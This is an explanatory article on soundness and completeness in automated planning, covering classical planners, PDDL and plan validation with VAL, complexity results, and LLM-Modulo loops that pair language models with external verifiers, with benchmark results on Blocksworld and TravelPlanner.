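# Soundness and completeness in planning with language models

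## What it means for a planner to be sound or complete

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. It developed in the 1960s through work on Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, a language for describing such problems and a program for solving them. The programs that descend from this work are called classical planners, and they search for plans using a formal description of the task. In recent years researchers have also described the task to a large language model, a program trained to predict text, and asked it to write the plan directly.

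A plan written by a language model usually reads well, whether or not it would work. Planning researchers therefore ask whether a planner is sound, meaning it never returns an invalid plan, and whether it is complete, meaning it returns a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. *Position* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026), an appeal for more rigour in the field, defines both properties in a single sentence, and planning researchers need little more explanation. Yet *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) observes that people who propose planning methods based on language models rarely analyse either. A language model that writes plans directly guarantees neither, and researchers disagree about whether to make up for this with an external verifier, a search algorithm, a classical planner, a machine-checked proof, or a better model.

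### States, actions and valid plans

Soundness and completeness both depend on what counts as a valid plan, and defining that requires a formal description of the task. In classical planning, a state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Each fact is an atom, which is a predicate applied to objects. For example, on(C, A) means that block C is on block A. Any atom not in the set counts as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption.

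An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can take place, and effects, which come in two lists: the atoms it adds and the atoms it deletes. Most preconditions demand that an atom be true, though some demand that one be false. When the preconditions hold in a state s, the action is applicable there, and it leads to the state

s′ = (s minus deletes) plus adds.

Everything the action does not mention stays as it was. If the preconditions fail, there is no next state at all.

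A planning task consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A valid plan is a sequence of actions that can be applied in order, starting from the initial state, to reach a state that satisfies the goal. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions, which have hardly changed in decades.

Blocksworld is the field's favourite small domain, a domain being a family of tasks that share the same kinds of objects and actions. It has blocks, a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. Four actions suffice:

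| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |

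Suppose there are three blocks, A, B and C. C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Substituting the blocks for x and y in the four rows of the action table gives 18 concrete actions, excluding those that put a block on itself.

Planners normally read such a task in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced it in 1998 for the first International Planning Competition, because the planners of the day accepted different input languages and nobody could easily compare them. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain file holds the predicates and the actions; the problem file holds the objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL the third row of the table looks like this, with "not" marking the deletes:

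```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

### Checking three plans

The standard program for checking a plan against a PDDL description is VAL. Its developers first wrote it for the third planning competition, to check the several thousand plans that entrants produced (Howey, Long and Fox 2004, *VAL*). On a task like this one, VAL starts from the initial state and takes the actions in order, testing each action's preconditions and then applying the transition rule. It tests the goal at the end, and does no searching. Howey and colleagues call a plan executable if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and valid if the final state also satisfies the goal.

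Here is a six-step plan that passes:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
| 1 | unstack(C, A) | ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B), holding(C) |
| 2 | put-down(C) | ontable(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
| 3 | pick-up(B) | ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(C), holding(B) |
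| 4 | stack(B, C) | ontable(A), ontable(C), on(B, C), clear(A), clear(B), handempty |
| 5 | pick-up(A) | ontable(C), on(B, C), clear(B), holding(A) |
| 6 | stack(A, B) | ontable(C), on(B, C), on(A, B), clear(A), handempty |

Both goal atoms appear in the last row, so the plan is valid.

Without its second step, the plan becomes unstack(C, A), pick-up(B), stack(B, C), pick-up(A), stack(A, B). This version fails at pick-up(B), whatever follows, though a reader skimming it could miss the error. The action needs ontable(B), clear(B) and handempty. The first two hold, but handempty does not, because the hand is still holding C. In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that the plan has failed. A more verbose mode names the failing action, and an advice mode adds what would have to change, in this case that handempty must become true. It does not suggest an action that would achieve this.

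A third plan is unstack(C, A), put-down(C), pick-up(A), stack(A, B). All four actions are applicable, but the final state contains on(A, B) and not on(B, C), so the plan is executable but invalid. The planner can't move B next, because A is now on top of it. Starting with the other half of the goal is no better, because putting B on C first leaves A under two blocks. Planning researchers call this task the Sussman anomaly and use it to show that a planner cannot always achieve the parts of a goal one after the other.

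*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) records these two kinds of failure separately, as "precondition violation" and "goal not reached". It also warns that checking only the outcome would miss cases in which an agent reaches the goal after taking an illegal step.

All these verdicts depend on how the task is described. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) describes the same three blocks without a hand, using operators that move a block from one place to another. Three moves then solve the task, and the six-step plan above is not well formed. Bylander also allows an operator with unmet preconditions to be applied, but it has no effect. Adding an impossible pick-up(A) after the first step of the valid plan would therefore leave the plan valid under his convention, but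 would make it invalid under PDDL's rules.

### Two separate properties

A good planner should be both sound and complete, but even a useless planner can have one of these properties. A planner that halts on every task without answering is perfectly sound, because it never returns an invalid plan. A planner that proposes every possible sequence of actions, in order of length, is complete because it eventually proposes every valid plan, but almost everything it proposes is wrong. In the three-block task, exactly one of the 18⁶ (34,012,224) sequences of six actions is valid, and no shorter sequence is.

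Serious planners can also have one property without the other. The original STRIPS program worked backwards from the goal, keeping a stack of subgoals and resolving whichever was on top. The *Position* paper by Katz and colleagues describes it as sound but incomplete, yet powerful for the 1970s.

Soundness and completeness have a slightly different meaning for verifiers. A sound verifier accepts only valid plans, and a complete verifier accepts every valid plan. A verifier that rejects everything is therefore sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. Pairing the planner that proposes every sequence with a sound and complete verifier, and returning the first sequence the verifier accepts, gives a sound and complete planner, though an extremely slow one. Its soundness comes entirely from the verifier. Its completeness comes from the generator, provided that the verifier accepts a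 valid plan when the generator proposes one.

Real verifiers can be both unsound and incomplete. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, compared VAL with their own validator, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. They found that VAL could confuse distinct atoms. If an action required predicate P to hold of the objects OA and OB, VAL accepted a state in which P held of O and AOB, because both pairs of names spell OAOB when joined. From this they built examples in which VAL accepted an invalid plan, a failure of soundness. VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan containing an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 competition instances. These are failures of completeness in practice. The false acceptances required oddly named objects and never occurred on the competition benchmarks, so they cast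 little doubt on published results.

Even a flawless program can only be correct under one interpretation of the planning language. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, give the example of PDDL's "Either" types, which let an object belong to one of several types and which people interpret differently. Howey and colleagues similarly pointed out that a proof that a planner is sound is relative to its authors' own formulation of the semantics. A description may also be clear but misstate the real task, in which case a valid plan can fail in the world.

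### Why checking is easier than finding

Checking a plan takes one pass. Each step requires a few look-ups and a few changes to a set, so the total time grows in proportion to the length of the plan. In the benchmark runs of Abdulaziz and Lammich, VAL's slowest check in any domain took about 0.6 seconds. The checking program can also be small. Abdulaziz and Koller consider this the main reason to trust a validator more than a planner, because a small program is easier to inspect and has fewer places where mistakes could go unnoticed.

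Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for propositional STRIPS, the formalism in which actions contain no variables. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists assume that they are harder than NP-complete problems. The proof starts from a bound on the length of a shortest plan. A task with n atoms has at most 2ⁿ states, because each state is a subset of the atoms. A plan that visits some state twice contains a loop, and cutting the loop out leaves a shorter valid plan. A shortest plan therefore has fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

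Bylander shows that polynomial memory is enough by describing a recursive test of whether one state can reach another within N steps. For every possible midpoint, the test checks whether the first state can reach the midpoint in half the steps and whether the midpoint can reach the second state in the other half. Starting from N = 2ⁿ, the recursion is n levels deep, so only about n states need to be in memory at once, though the running time can still be exponential. To show that planning is at least as hard as every problem solvable in polynomial memory, Bylander translates any Turing machine with a polynomially bounded tape into a planning task. Atoms record the symbol in each cell and the machine's position and internal state, three operators carry out each transition, and a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. Operators with two preconditions and two effects are enough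 for this translation, so planning is this hard even when the actions are simple.

A binary counter shows how long plans can get. Let n atoms stand for the digits of a binary number, all false at the start, with the goal that all be true. Each digit has one action, which requires that digit to be false and every lower digit to be true, and which turns that digit on and the lower ones off. At each step exactly one action is applicable, and it adds 1 to the number. The only plan therefore has 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is Bylander's limit. With 20 atoms and 20 actions, the task description fits on a page, but the plan has 1,048,575 steps. The claim that checking is easy therefore needs a qualification, because checking is fast only relative to the length of the plan, which can be enormous relative to the task.

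*Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) explains that if solvable tasks always have plans of polynomial length, deciding whether a plan exists is in NP, because such plans can be verified in polynomial time. The paper studies the simplest kind of task, in which every action has one precondition and one effect. Nobody knows whether the shortest plans for these tasks can grow exponentially with the number of variables, but the results so far suggest they can't. Using a program that solves logical formulas, the team proved that the longest shortest plan has 29 actions for five variables and 39 for six, while a counter that steps through every state would need 31 and 63. The proof for six variables took about two weeks on one processor core.

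PSPACE-completeness also describes the worst case over all domains, and many domains are much easier. In Blocksworld, anyone can find a plan quickly by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. The valid plan above does this. Katz and colleagues note in their *Position* paper that finding a shortest plan is NP-complete even in Blocksworld, and they caution against drawing conclusions about planning in general from domains that such a simple recipe solves.

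### A search with both guarantees

Breadth-first search is a simple algorithm that is both sound and complete. It keeps a queue of states, starting with only the initial state, and a record of every state it has reached. It takes the state at the front of the queue and, if that state satisfies the goal, returns the actions that led there. Otherwise, it applies every applicable action, discards any resulting state already on record, and adds the rest to the back of the queue. It then repeats the process with the next state.

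The search is sound because of how it adds states to the queue. It starts with the initial state and adds every other state by applying an applicable action to a state that was in the queue earlier. The actions stored with a state therefore form an executable plan, and the search returns them only after the goal test has succeeded.

The search is also complete. If a valid plan exists, the first state of a shortest one enters the queue. Whenever a state on that plan's path reaches the front, the search either stops with a plan or tries every applicable action, including the one that leads to the next state on the path. The goal state therefore enters the queue too, unless the search has already returned another plan. The search must also end, because the number of states is finite and none enters the queue twice. If the queue runs empty, no plan exists. In contrast, the planner that proposes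 every sequence runs forever on an unsolvable task unless it has a limit such as Bylander's 2ⁿ.

The three-block task has 22 reachable states. One is the initial state, and 2, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 4 lie at distances of one to six steps from it. The goal state is among the last four, so breadth-first search visits most of the states before it finds the six-step plan. With ten blocks there are about 105 million reachable states. The guarantee still holds, but only if the computer has enough memory for the search. Most of the ingenuity in designing classical planners therefore goes into heuristics, functions that guide the search by estimating the distance to the goal.

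Cutting the search short saves computation but loses the guarantee of completeness. With a depth limit of five steps, the search finds no plan for the three-block task, although one exists. A search that keeps only the few most promising states at each level may discard one that it needs. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, object on these grounds to a group of methods that run a tree search with a language model inside it. Because every call to the model is slow, these methods restrict depth, width or the size of the queue, and so lose soundness and completeness. Using the model to supply the next states and judge whether the goal holds also undermines soundness, because a mistake in either can let an invalid plan through. If ordinary code does these jobs instead, it must also be correct, since the proof above assumes that the code lists exactly the right successors.

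Researchers sometimes limit completeness on purpose. *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages* (2016) relies on an outside planning component and analyses how much computation it takes to test whether that component is sound and complete. The completeness test considers only short plans, meaning those of polynomial size. This property is weaker than full completeness, but it is well defined, and a user can tell that it doesn't cover longer plans.

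### Why sampled text has neither

A language model writes a plan one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling program picks one. Nothing in this procedure checks whether an action's preconditions hold. The model may well have learned to keep track of the blocks, and training can make "pick up B" very unlikely while the hand is full. But the standard final step of the calculation gives every token a probability above zero, so an invalid plan is always possible, and a planner that can produce even one is unsound.

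Completeness fails for a different reason. Each sample follows a single path through the possible text, without recording the alternatives or going back to try them. If a valid plan has probability p, producing it takes 1/p independent samples on average, and no fixed number of samples guarantees it. Many systems always choose the most probable token or exclude improbable ones, which can reduce a valid plan's probability to zero.

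The severity of this problem depends on p. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. It would then produce a correct six-step plan 94% of the time, but a correct 1,000-step plan only about once in 23,000 attempts. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide to how quickly the chance of a correct plan falls as plans get longer. Katz and colleagues accept in their *Position* paper that sampling and checking works when valid plans are common among the candidates, or when the model concentrates its samples on them, typically because they resemble patterns it has seen before. In other cases, they argue, the number of samples needed can explode.

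Output length also limits which plans a model can write. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, some of which need more than 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 of its allotted reasoning tokens. The counter with twenty atoms needs over a million actions. A model with an output limit below that cannot write out the plan, however good it is at planning, though it could write a short program that prints it.

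Language models can still plan well without these guarantees. Corrêa and colleagues found that the best ones now compete with strong classical planners in coverage, the number of benchmark tasks solved with a valid plan. They also state that planning with a language model guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, and they ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed. This check protects the user from invalid plans to the extent that VAL itself is sound, but it doesn't help with tasks for which the model never produced a valid plan.

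## Letting the model propose and an external verifier decide

Corrêa and colleagues ran their models' plans through VAL and discarded the ones that failed. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose LLM-Modulo, which sends a failed plan back to the language model with a list of its faults and repeats this until a plan passes. They think a language model can neither plan nor check plans reliably by itself, but is a good source of candidate plans because it has approximate knowledge of almost everything people do.

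The main attraction is that nobody has to trust the model, since a separate program decides what the user sees. The arrangement also suits tasks that classical planners can't handle. A classical planner needs the whole task in one formal language, and its search has to cope with everything in that description. Checkers are easier to combine. One program can test preconditions, another can add up costs, and a simulator can test whether a robot's movements are possible. A new requirement takes one more checker and no changes to the rest of the system. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this with NASA's mission planning, in which people and programs each examine a draft plan from their own point of view and can at most report no objection.

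An extreme example is StegPoet, a task introduced in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). The model must write a poem, story or essay that hides a list of numbers. It chooses a code word for each number and works the words into the text in order, well spaced out. Nobody has a planner for writing children's verse, but a short program can check whether the text encodes the right message. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved none of the 101 validation tasks in one try. In a loop with the checking program, it solved 47, and giving the remaining tasks to the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the total to 88.

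Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner may need orders of magnitude less computation on tasks it can solve. Their case is therefore strongest for tasks like StegPoet, which are easy to check but hard to describe to a planner.

### How the loop works

The loop starts with a prompt describing the task, and the model writes a candidate plan. A set of critics then checks the plan. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether preconditions hold or the plan stays within budget, and VAL can serve as one if the task has a PDDL description. Soft critics judge style or preference and may be language models themselves. Some critics need the plan in a special format, and a language model can convert it.

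If every hard critic accepts the plan, the loop returns it. Otherwise a program called the meta-controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model generates another plan. The feedback can be a bare rejection, one fault, all the faults or a suggested repair. The meta-controller can also prompt the model for a different kind of plan, so that it does not keep producing variations on the same mistake.

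The faulty Blocksworld plan from the previous section would need at least two passes through this loop. VAL's advice would identify the missing condition, handempty, and the model would have to infer that put-down(C) achieves it.

A less tidy example is TravelPlanner, a benchmark of 1,225 travel requests that Jian Xie and colleagues released in 2024. Each request gives a route, dates, a budget and sometimes other requirements, such as a type of room. The system must choose transport, meals, attractions and accommodation from a supplied database. A plan passes only if it meets the request and satisfies commonsense rules, such as ending in the city where the trip began. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to plan three days in Myrtle Beach on $1,400. The model chose a room with a longer minimum stay and, for the third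 day, a breakfast that was invalid or missing from the database. The next prompt contained the original request, the rejected plan and these two errors.

Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of this inner loop. An expert helps build the critics once per domain, and a user may clarify a request once per task, but nobody coaches the model between attempts. Coaching would take too much time, and it would make the results hard to interpret, because a person who keeps hinting at the right plan may be doing the planning. They cite Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unconscious cues.

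### What the loop guarantees

Soundness depends entirely on the verifier, as it does for the planner that proposes every sequence of actions. The loop returns only plans that the verifier has accepted, so if the verifier is sound, every returned plan is valid, no matter how many bad plans the model proposes.

When the loop reaches its limit of rounds, it must return nothing, because returning its last or best candidate would make it unsound. The user must also receive the exact version of the plan that the verifier checked, since converting it to another format could introduce a mistake.

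Completeness requires more. The model must eventually propose a valid plan, the verifier must accept it, and the loop must not stop before then. Suppose that each try is independent and produces a valid plan with probability p, and that the verifier makes no mistakes. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance p that one try is valid | 15 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
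|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If p, the probability that a proposed plan is valid, is above zero, a loop without a limit finds a valid plan with probability 1, but the user doesn't know p. After 100 rejections, p may be 0.001 or zero, and the task may have no valid plan. Breadth-first search would determine whether one exists, given enough memory.

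Mistakes by the verifier change these figures. If it wrongly rejects half of the valid plans at random, the effective value of p halves, and with p = 0.05 the chance of success within 15 tries drops from 54% to 32%. Wrongly accepting plans is worse, especially with a weak model. Let f be the chance that the verifier accepts an invalid plan. The share of returned plans that are invalid is then

(1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + p).

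If the verifier accepts 1% of invalid plans (f = 0.01) and half of the model's proposals are valid (p = 0.5), about 1% of the returned plans are invalid. If only 5% of the proposals are valid (p = 0.05), 16% of the returned plans are invalid, because the verifier checks nineteen invalid plans for every valid one. So the guarantee holds "however bad the model" only if the verifier is strictly sound. If it is very accurate but not sound, the share of invalid plans returned depends heavily on the quality of the model.

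The formula also assumes that p is the same for every task, but in practice it varies widely. Lee and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the 180 validation requests in TravelPlanner, and it solved 5.6% of them with one try each. If p were 0.056 for every request, a hundred independent tries at each would solve about 99.7% of them, but the model solved only 55.6% with up to 800 tries. On the other 80 requests, p must have been close to zero.

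Feedback helps because it can change p. With the same limit of 800 candidates, the model solved 82.8% when the team let it revise them using the verifier's feedback. Their own method, Mind Evolution, which keeps a population of plans, combines the better ones and revises the results, reached 95.6%. Lee and colleagues suspect that independent tries did badly because the prompt leaves out some of the commonsense rules, such as never visiting the same restaurant twice, and a model can learn of such a rule only from a rejection. On another benchmark task, planning a route through several cities, the prompt states the constraints explicitly, and independent tries did slightly better than plain revision, at 77.2% against 74.4%.

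### A "complete set of sound verifiers"

Gundawar and colleagues write that LLM-Modulo pairs a language model with a "complete set of sound verifiers". "Complete" describes the set and means that every constraint has a checker. This differs from the completeness of a planner or of a single verifier.

Suppose a plan is valid exactly when it satisfies constraints C₁ to Cₖ. A critic for Cᵢ is sound if it accepts only plans that satisfy Cᵢ. If every constraint has a sound critic, a plan that passes them all is valid. If a travel planner has no budget critic, it can return a trip that costs twice what the traveller has, even if every other critic is sound. The system therefore needs a complete set of critics to be sound, but having one doesn't help it find a plan.

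One of their own test tasks is to arrange a day so as to meet as many friends as possible. Apart from the format checker, the only critic they describe tests whether each meeting is feasible, meaning that both people are in the right place at the right time. A schedule that meets three friends when five were possible would pass that critic, even though it doesn't achieve the task's goal. Checking feasibility takes one pass through the schedule, but checking that no better schedule exists can be as hard as finding one.

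Gundawar and colleagues also found a verifier that was incomplete in the usual sense. The original scoring program for a calendar-scheduling task compared each answer with a single stored solution, so it rejected other correct answers when several meeting times were valid. They rewrote it to accept any valid time.

### Tests with GPT-4 and its successors

The first experiments used classical planning domains. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks each, and the model solved 34% in one try. GPT-4 then retried 50 of the tasks it had failed, with up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, and solved 41 of them after an average of 3.7 rounds. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, it solved 35 of 50 tasks it had previously failed.

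Kambhampati and colleagues later quote these results as accuracies of 82% and 70%. These figures understate overall accuracy because the tests covered only tasks that GPT-4 had already failed. If the 50 Blocksworld tasks were typical of GPT-4's failures, overall Blocksworld accuracy would be about 88%.

The loop helped much less with a disguised version of Blocksworld, in which pick-up becomes "attack", unstack becomes "feast" and so on. The disguise makes no difference to a classical planner, but GPT-4 solved only 5 of 50 earlier failures, even with VAL's help. VAL found those five plans valid, just like the ones in ordinary Blocksworld. But GPT-4 proposed fewer good candidates once the names changed, so the loop lost most of its coverage.

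Gundawar and colleagues ran a larger test in 2024, using the 180 validation requests of TravelPlanner and three tasks from Natural Plan, a benchmark by Huaixiu Steven Zheng and colleagues. Trip Planning has 1,600 routes through three to ten cities, Meeting Planning has 1,000 days of meeting friends, and Calendar Scheduling has 1,000 searches for a free slot. These are scheduling problems, in which a valid plan is one that satisfies a list of constraints. Each model had one direct attempt and then up to ten rounds in the loop:

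| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip Planning | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting Planning | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar Scheduling | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

The loop improved every result but left three quarters of the travel requests without a plan. On the 200 hardest Trip Planning tasks, with ten cities each, GPT-4o went from no correct answers to 6, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 8 to 15. GPT-4o-mini solved none of them with or without the loop, as expected from the bottom row of the probability table.

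Gundawar and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the same prompt would normally produce the same plan again. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore have come from what the loop added to the prompt rather than from repeated sampling. When they added variety by asking GPT-4o-mini for several schedules at each step and exploring them as a tree, its Calendar Scheduling score after ten steps rose from 61.6% to 87.4%.

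### How much the verifier should reveal

Gundawar and colleagues studied what the feedback should contain. In Calendar Scheduling, GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse when told only that its answer was wrong than when given a full list of errors, but naming a single error worked about as well as the full list. In TravelPlanner, they also deleted hotels from the database in the prompt once a critic had ruled them out, which raised GPT-4o's score from 21% to 36%.

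Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, compared different kinds of feedback. They generated 50 small text adventure games, each solvable in a few commands, and gave two small models four attempts per game. With only an error message giving the position of the bad command, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 28% of the games and Llama-3.1-8B won 16%. Adding a clearly labelled location and the rejected command made little difference, with scores of 36% and 18%. Adding a list of up to twelve commands that would have worked at that point raised the scores to 72% and 58%. On a subset of 15 games, allowing eight attempts instead of four did not help the models that received only the error message.

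In the faulty Blocksworld plan, the list would contain only three actions after unstack(C, A): put-down(C), stack(C, A) and stack(C, B). The missing step is put-down(C). But to produce the list, the verifier needs code that finds every applicable action in a given state. That code and a goal test are almost everything breadth-first search needs, so making the feedback more helpful also brings the verifier closer to being a planner.

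In *GAVEL* (2026), the validator itself repairs plans for handling objects, using its model of the actions. If a plan calls for grasping something out of reach, the validator inserts a step to go there, and if the object is in a closed container, it inserts a step to open it. It sends the language model only the faults it can't fix. Valmeekam and colleagues had earlier left all the repairs to LPG, a classical planner that starts from a flawed plan and fixes it. In Blocksworld, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's plan, against 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. All the resulting plans were valid. In the disguised domain, starting from GPT-4's plans gave no such advantage.

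### Stronger models in the loop

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities of the Reasoning Model o1* that it was considerably more accurate than earlier models. They then put o1 in a loop with a sound verifier, which improved its results further and guaranteed that any plan the verifier accepted was correct, a guarantee o1 alone could not provide.

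They also argue that accuracy alone is misleading, because o1's answers were slow and expensive, and the cost was hard to predict. In a case study, other ways of spending the same money did just as well. Lee and colleagues' figures support this. One try with o1-preview cost about $0.60 per travel request and solved 11.7%, while Mind Evolution with the much cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.29 and solved 95.6%. The comparison gives the loop an advantage, though, because o1-preview had no verifier to learn the unstated rules from.

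Scores in such experiments depend as much on the surrounding system as on the model. GPT-4o reached 24% on TravelPlanner in Gundawar and colleagues' loop. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), a refinement loop raised GPT-4o's score from 25% to 35% in one comparison and from 20% to 45% in another. *TriFlow* (2025), which splits the work into retrieval, planning and up to eight rounds of refinement, reached 91.1% with the same model on the 180 validation requests. But it delivered a plan for every request, and 16 of those plans were invalid. Gundawar and colleagues' loop solved far fewer requests and returned nothing for the rest. The higher score is probably worth more for a holiday, but a user who needs a guarantee would choose the loop.

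Newer models make fewer mistakes but still need checking on difficult tasks. *PlanningBench* (2026) scores plans against a checklist for each task. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, satisfied 92% of the requirements on average but met all of them on only 63% of the tasks. A plan that breaks a single requirement is still invalid, so a verifier has to cover every constraint.

The travel company Trip.com has tested GPT-5.4 in an LLM-Modulo loop on requests from its own users. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports separately how many plans were well formed and how many of those obeyed commonsense rules on matters such as opening hours and transport. For requests in the users' own words, the share that passed both checks, found by multiplying the two rates, rose from 70% with a single answer to 82% with the loop. The average time rose from 28 seconds to 107. This version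 of the loop was not sound, because it stopped after at most three rounds and some plans it returned were well formed but still broke the rules.

Qu and colleagues considered the loop too slow for interactive use, so they used the verifier to train a model instead. They rewarded Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, for plans that satisfied their rule-based checks. After training, its plans passed both tests 71% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.4's direct answers, and took 14 seconds. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) similarly uses VAL as a training reward. Such training raises p, but it gives no guarantee unless the verifier also checks the finished plans. A developer can do both, and has little reason to skip the final check, since a rule-based check takes far less time than another call to the model.

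The name LLM-Modulo can refer to different kinds of systems. *SokoBench* (2026) uses it for a pipeline in which the language model describes the task as a PDDL problem and a classical planner finds the plan. Even a planner that works perfectly can miss a mistake in that description.

### Who writes the verifier

The guarantee depends on a sound verifier, and someone has to write it. Kambhampati and colleagues raise this objection themselves, against researchers who credit a language model with successes that depended on a simulator. Most of the experiments above avoid the problem because their benchmarks came with scoring programs that could also serve as critics. Gundawar and colleagues used such programs in all four tasks, so their scores show how well a loop can perform in the favourable case where a good verifier already exists.

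In reply, Kambhampati and colleagues point out that the work is needed only once per domain, and that language models can do much of it. A model can draft the actions, preconditions and effects of a PDDL domain for an expert to correct, or write a checking program directly. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write the critics, giving it the purpose of each one, the available database functions and the format of the plans. After small corrections to syntax and function calls, these critics worked as well as the benchmark's own. The result is encouraging, but they could establish it only because they had the benchmark's critics for comparison. In a new domain, an expert would have to read the code and notice what was missing.

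The loop can miss errors that its verifier doesn't test for. Ray and Goyal gave Qwen 15 small programming tasks and had the validator run one test on each answer. All 15 answers passed at the first attempt, so the loop stopped, but one of them failed the full set of tests that the researchers had held back. Feedback could not have repaired that answer because the validator had detected no failure.

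The loop is harder to justify in classical domains, because a classical planner can read the same PDDL description that VAL uses to check plans. Anyone who can run the verifier on a Blocksworld plan can therefore run a planner on the task, and get both soundness and completeness without a language model. The counterargument is that many useful critics don't together provide a description that a planner could search. Trip.com's results support this for requests in ordinary language. Two systems that used GPT-5.4 to translate such requests into solver input produced well-formed plans for only 13% and 2% of them, compared with 95% for the loop, mainly because they treated vague wishes as strict constraints.

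## Letting the model write the search code

In *Thought of Search*, Katz and colleagues propose that the language model write code for a search algorithm to use, instead of writing plans. For each domain, the model writes a successor function, which lists the states reachable from a given state in one action, and a goal test, which checks whether a state satisfies the goal. A standard algorithm such as breadth-first search needs little else, and it then solves every task in the domain without calling the model again. If both functions are correct, the system is as sound and complete as the algorithm.

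### The cost of asking the model at every step

The proposal is a reaction to methods that call the model throughout the search. In Tree of Thoughts, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model suggests several ways to continue each partial solution and rates the results. A program keeps the best few and repeats the process. Reasoning via Planning, by Shibo Hao and colleagues, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many trial paths and favours moves that have turned out well so far. The model predicts where each move leads and how promising it is. Sharon complains in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* that researchers describe such methods in inconsistent terms, which makes their properties hard to compare.

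Yao and colleagues tested their method on the 24 Game. The player gets four numbers and must make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. A state is the list of numbers still available. Each move replaces two of them with the result of one operation, so every solution takes three moves.

The game is small. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair a, b gives up to six results (a + b, a × b, a − b, b − a, a ÷ b and b ÷ a), which makes 36 successors. Each of those has up to 18 successors, and each of those up to 6. The total is

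1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573 states,

which an ordinary program can search in milliseconds. If Tree of Thoughts considers five continuations of each state and keeps five states at each level, it sees at most 75 states, or 1.6% of the total. It is therefore neither complete nor sound: the solution may lie elsewhere, and the model can miscalculate or lose a number. Yao and colleagues reported solving 75% of 100 medium-difficulty games, with about 100 calls to the model per game.

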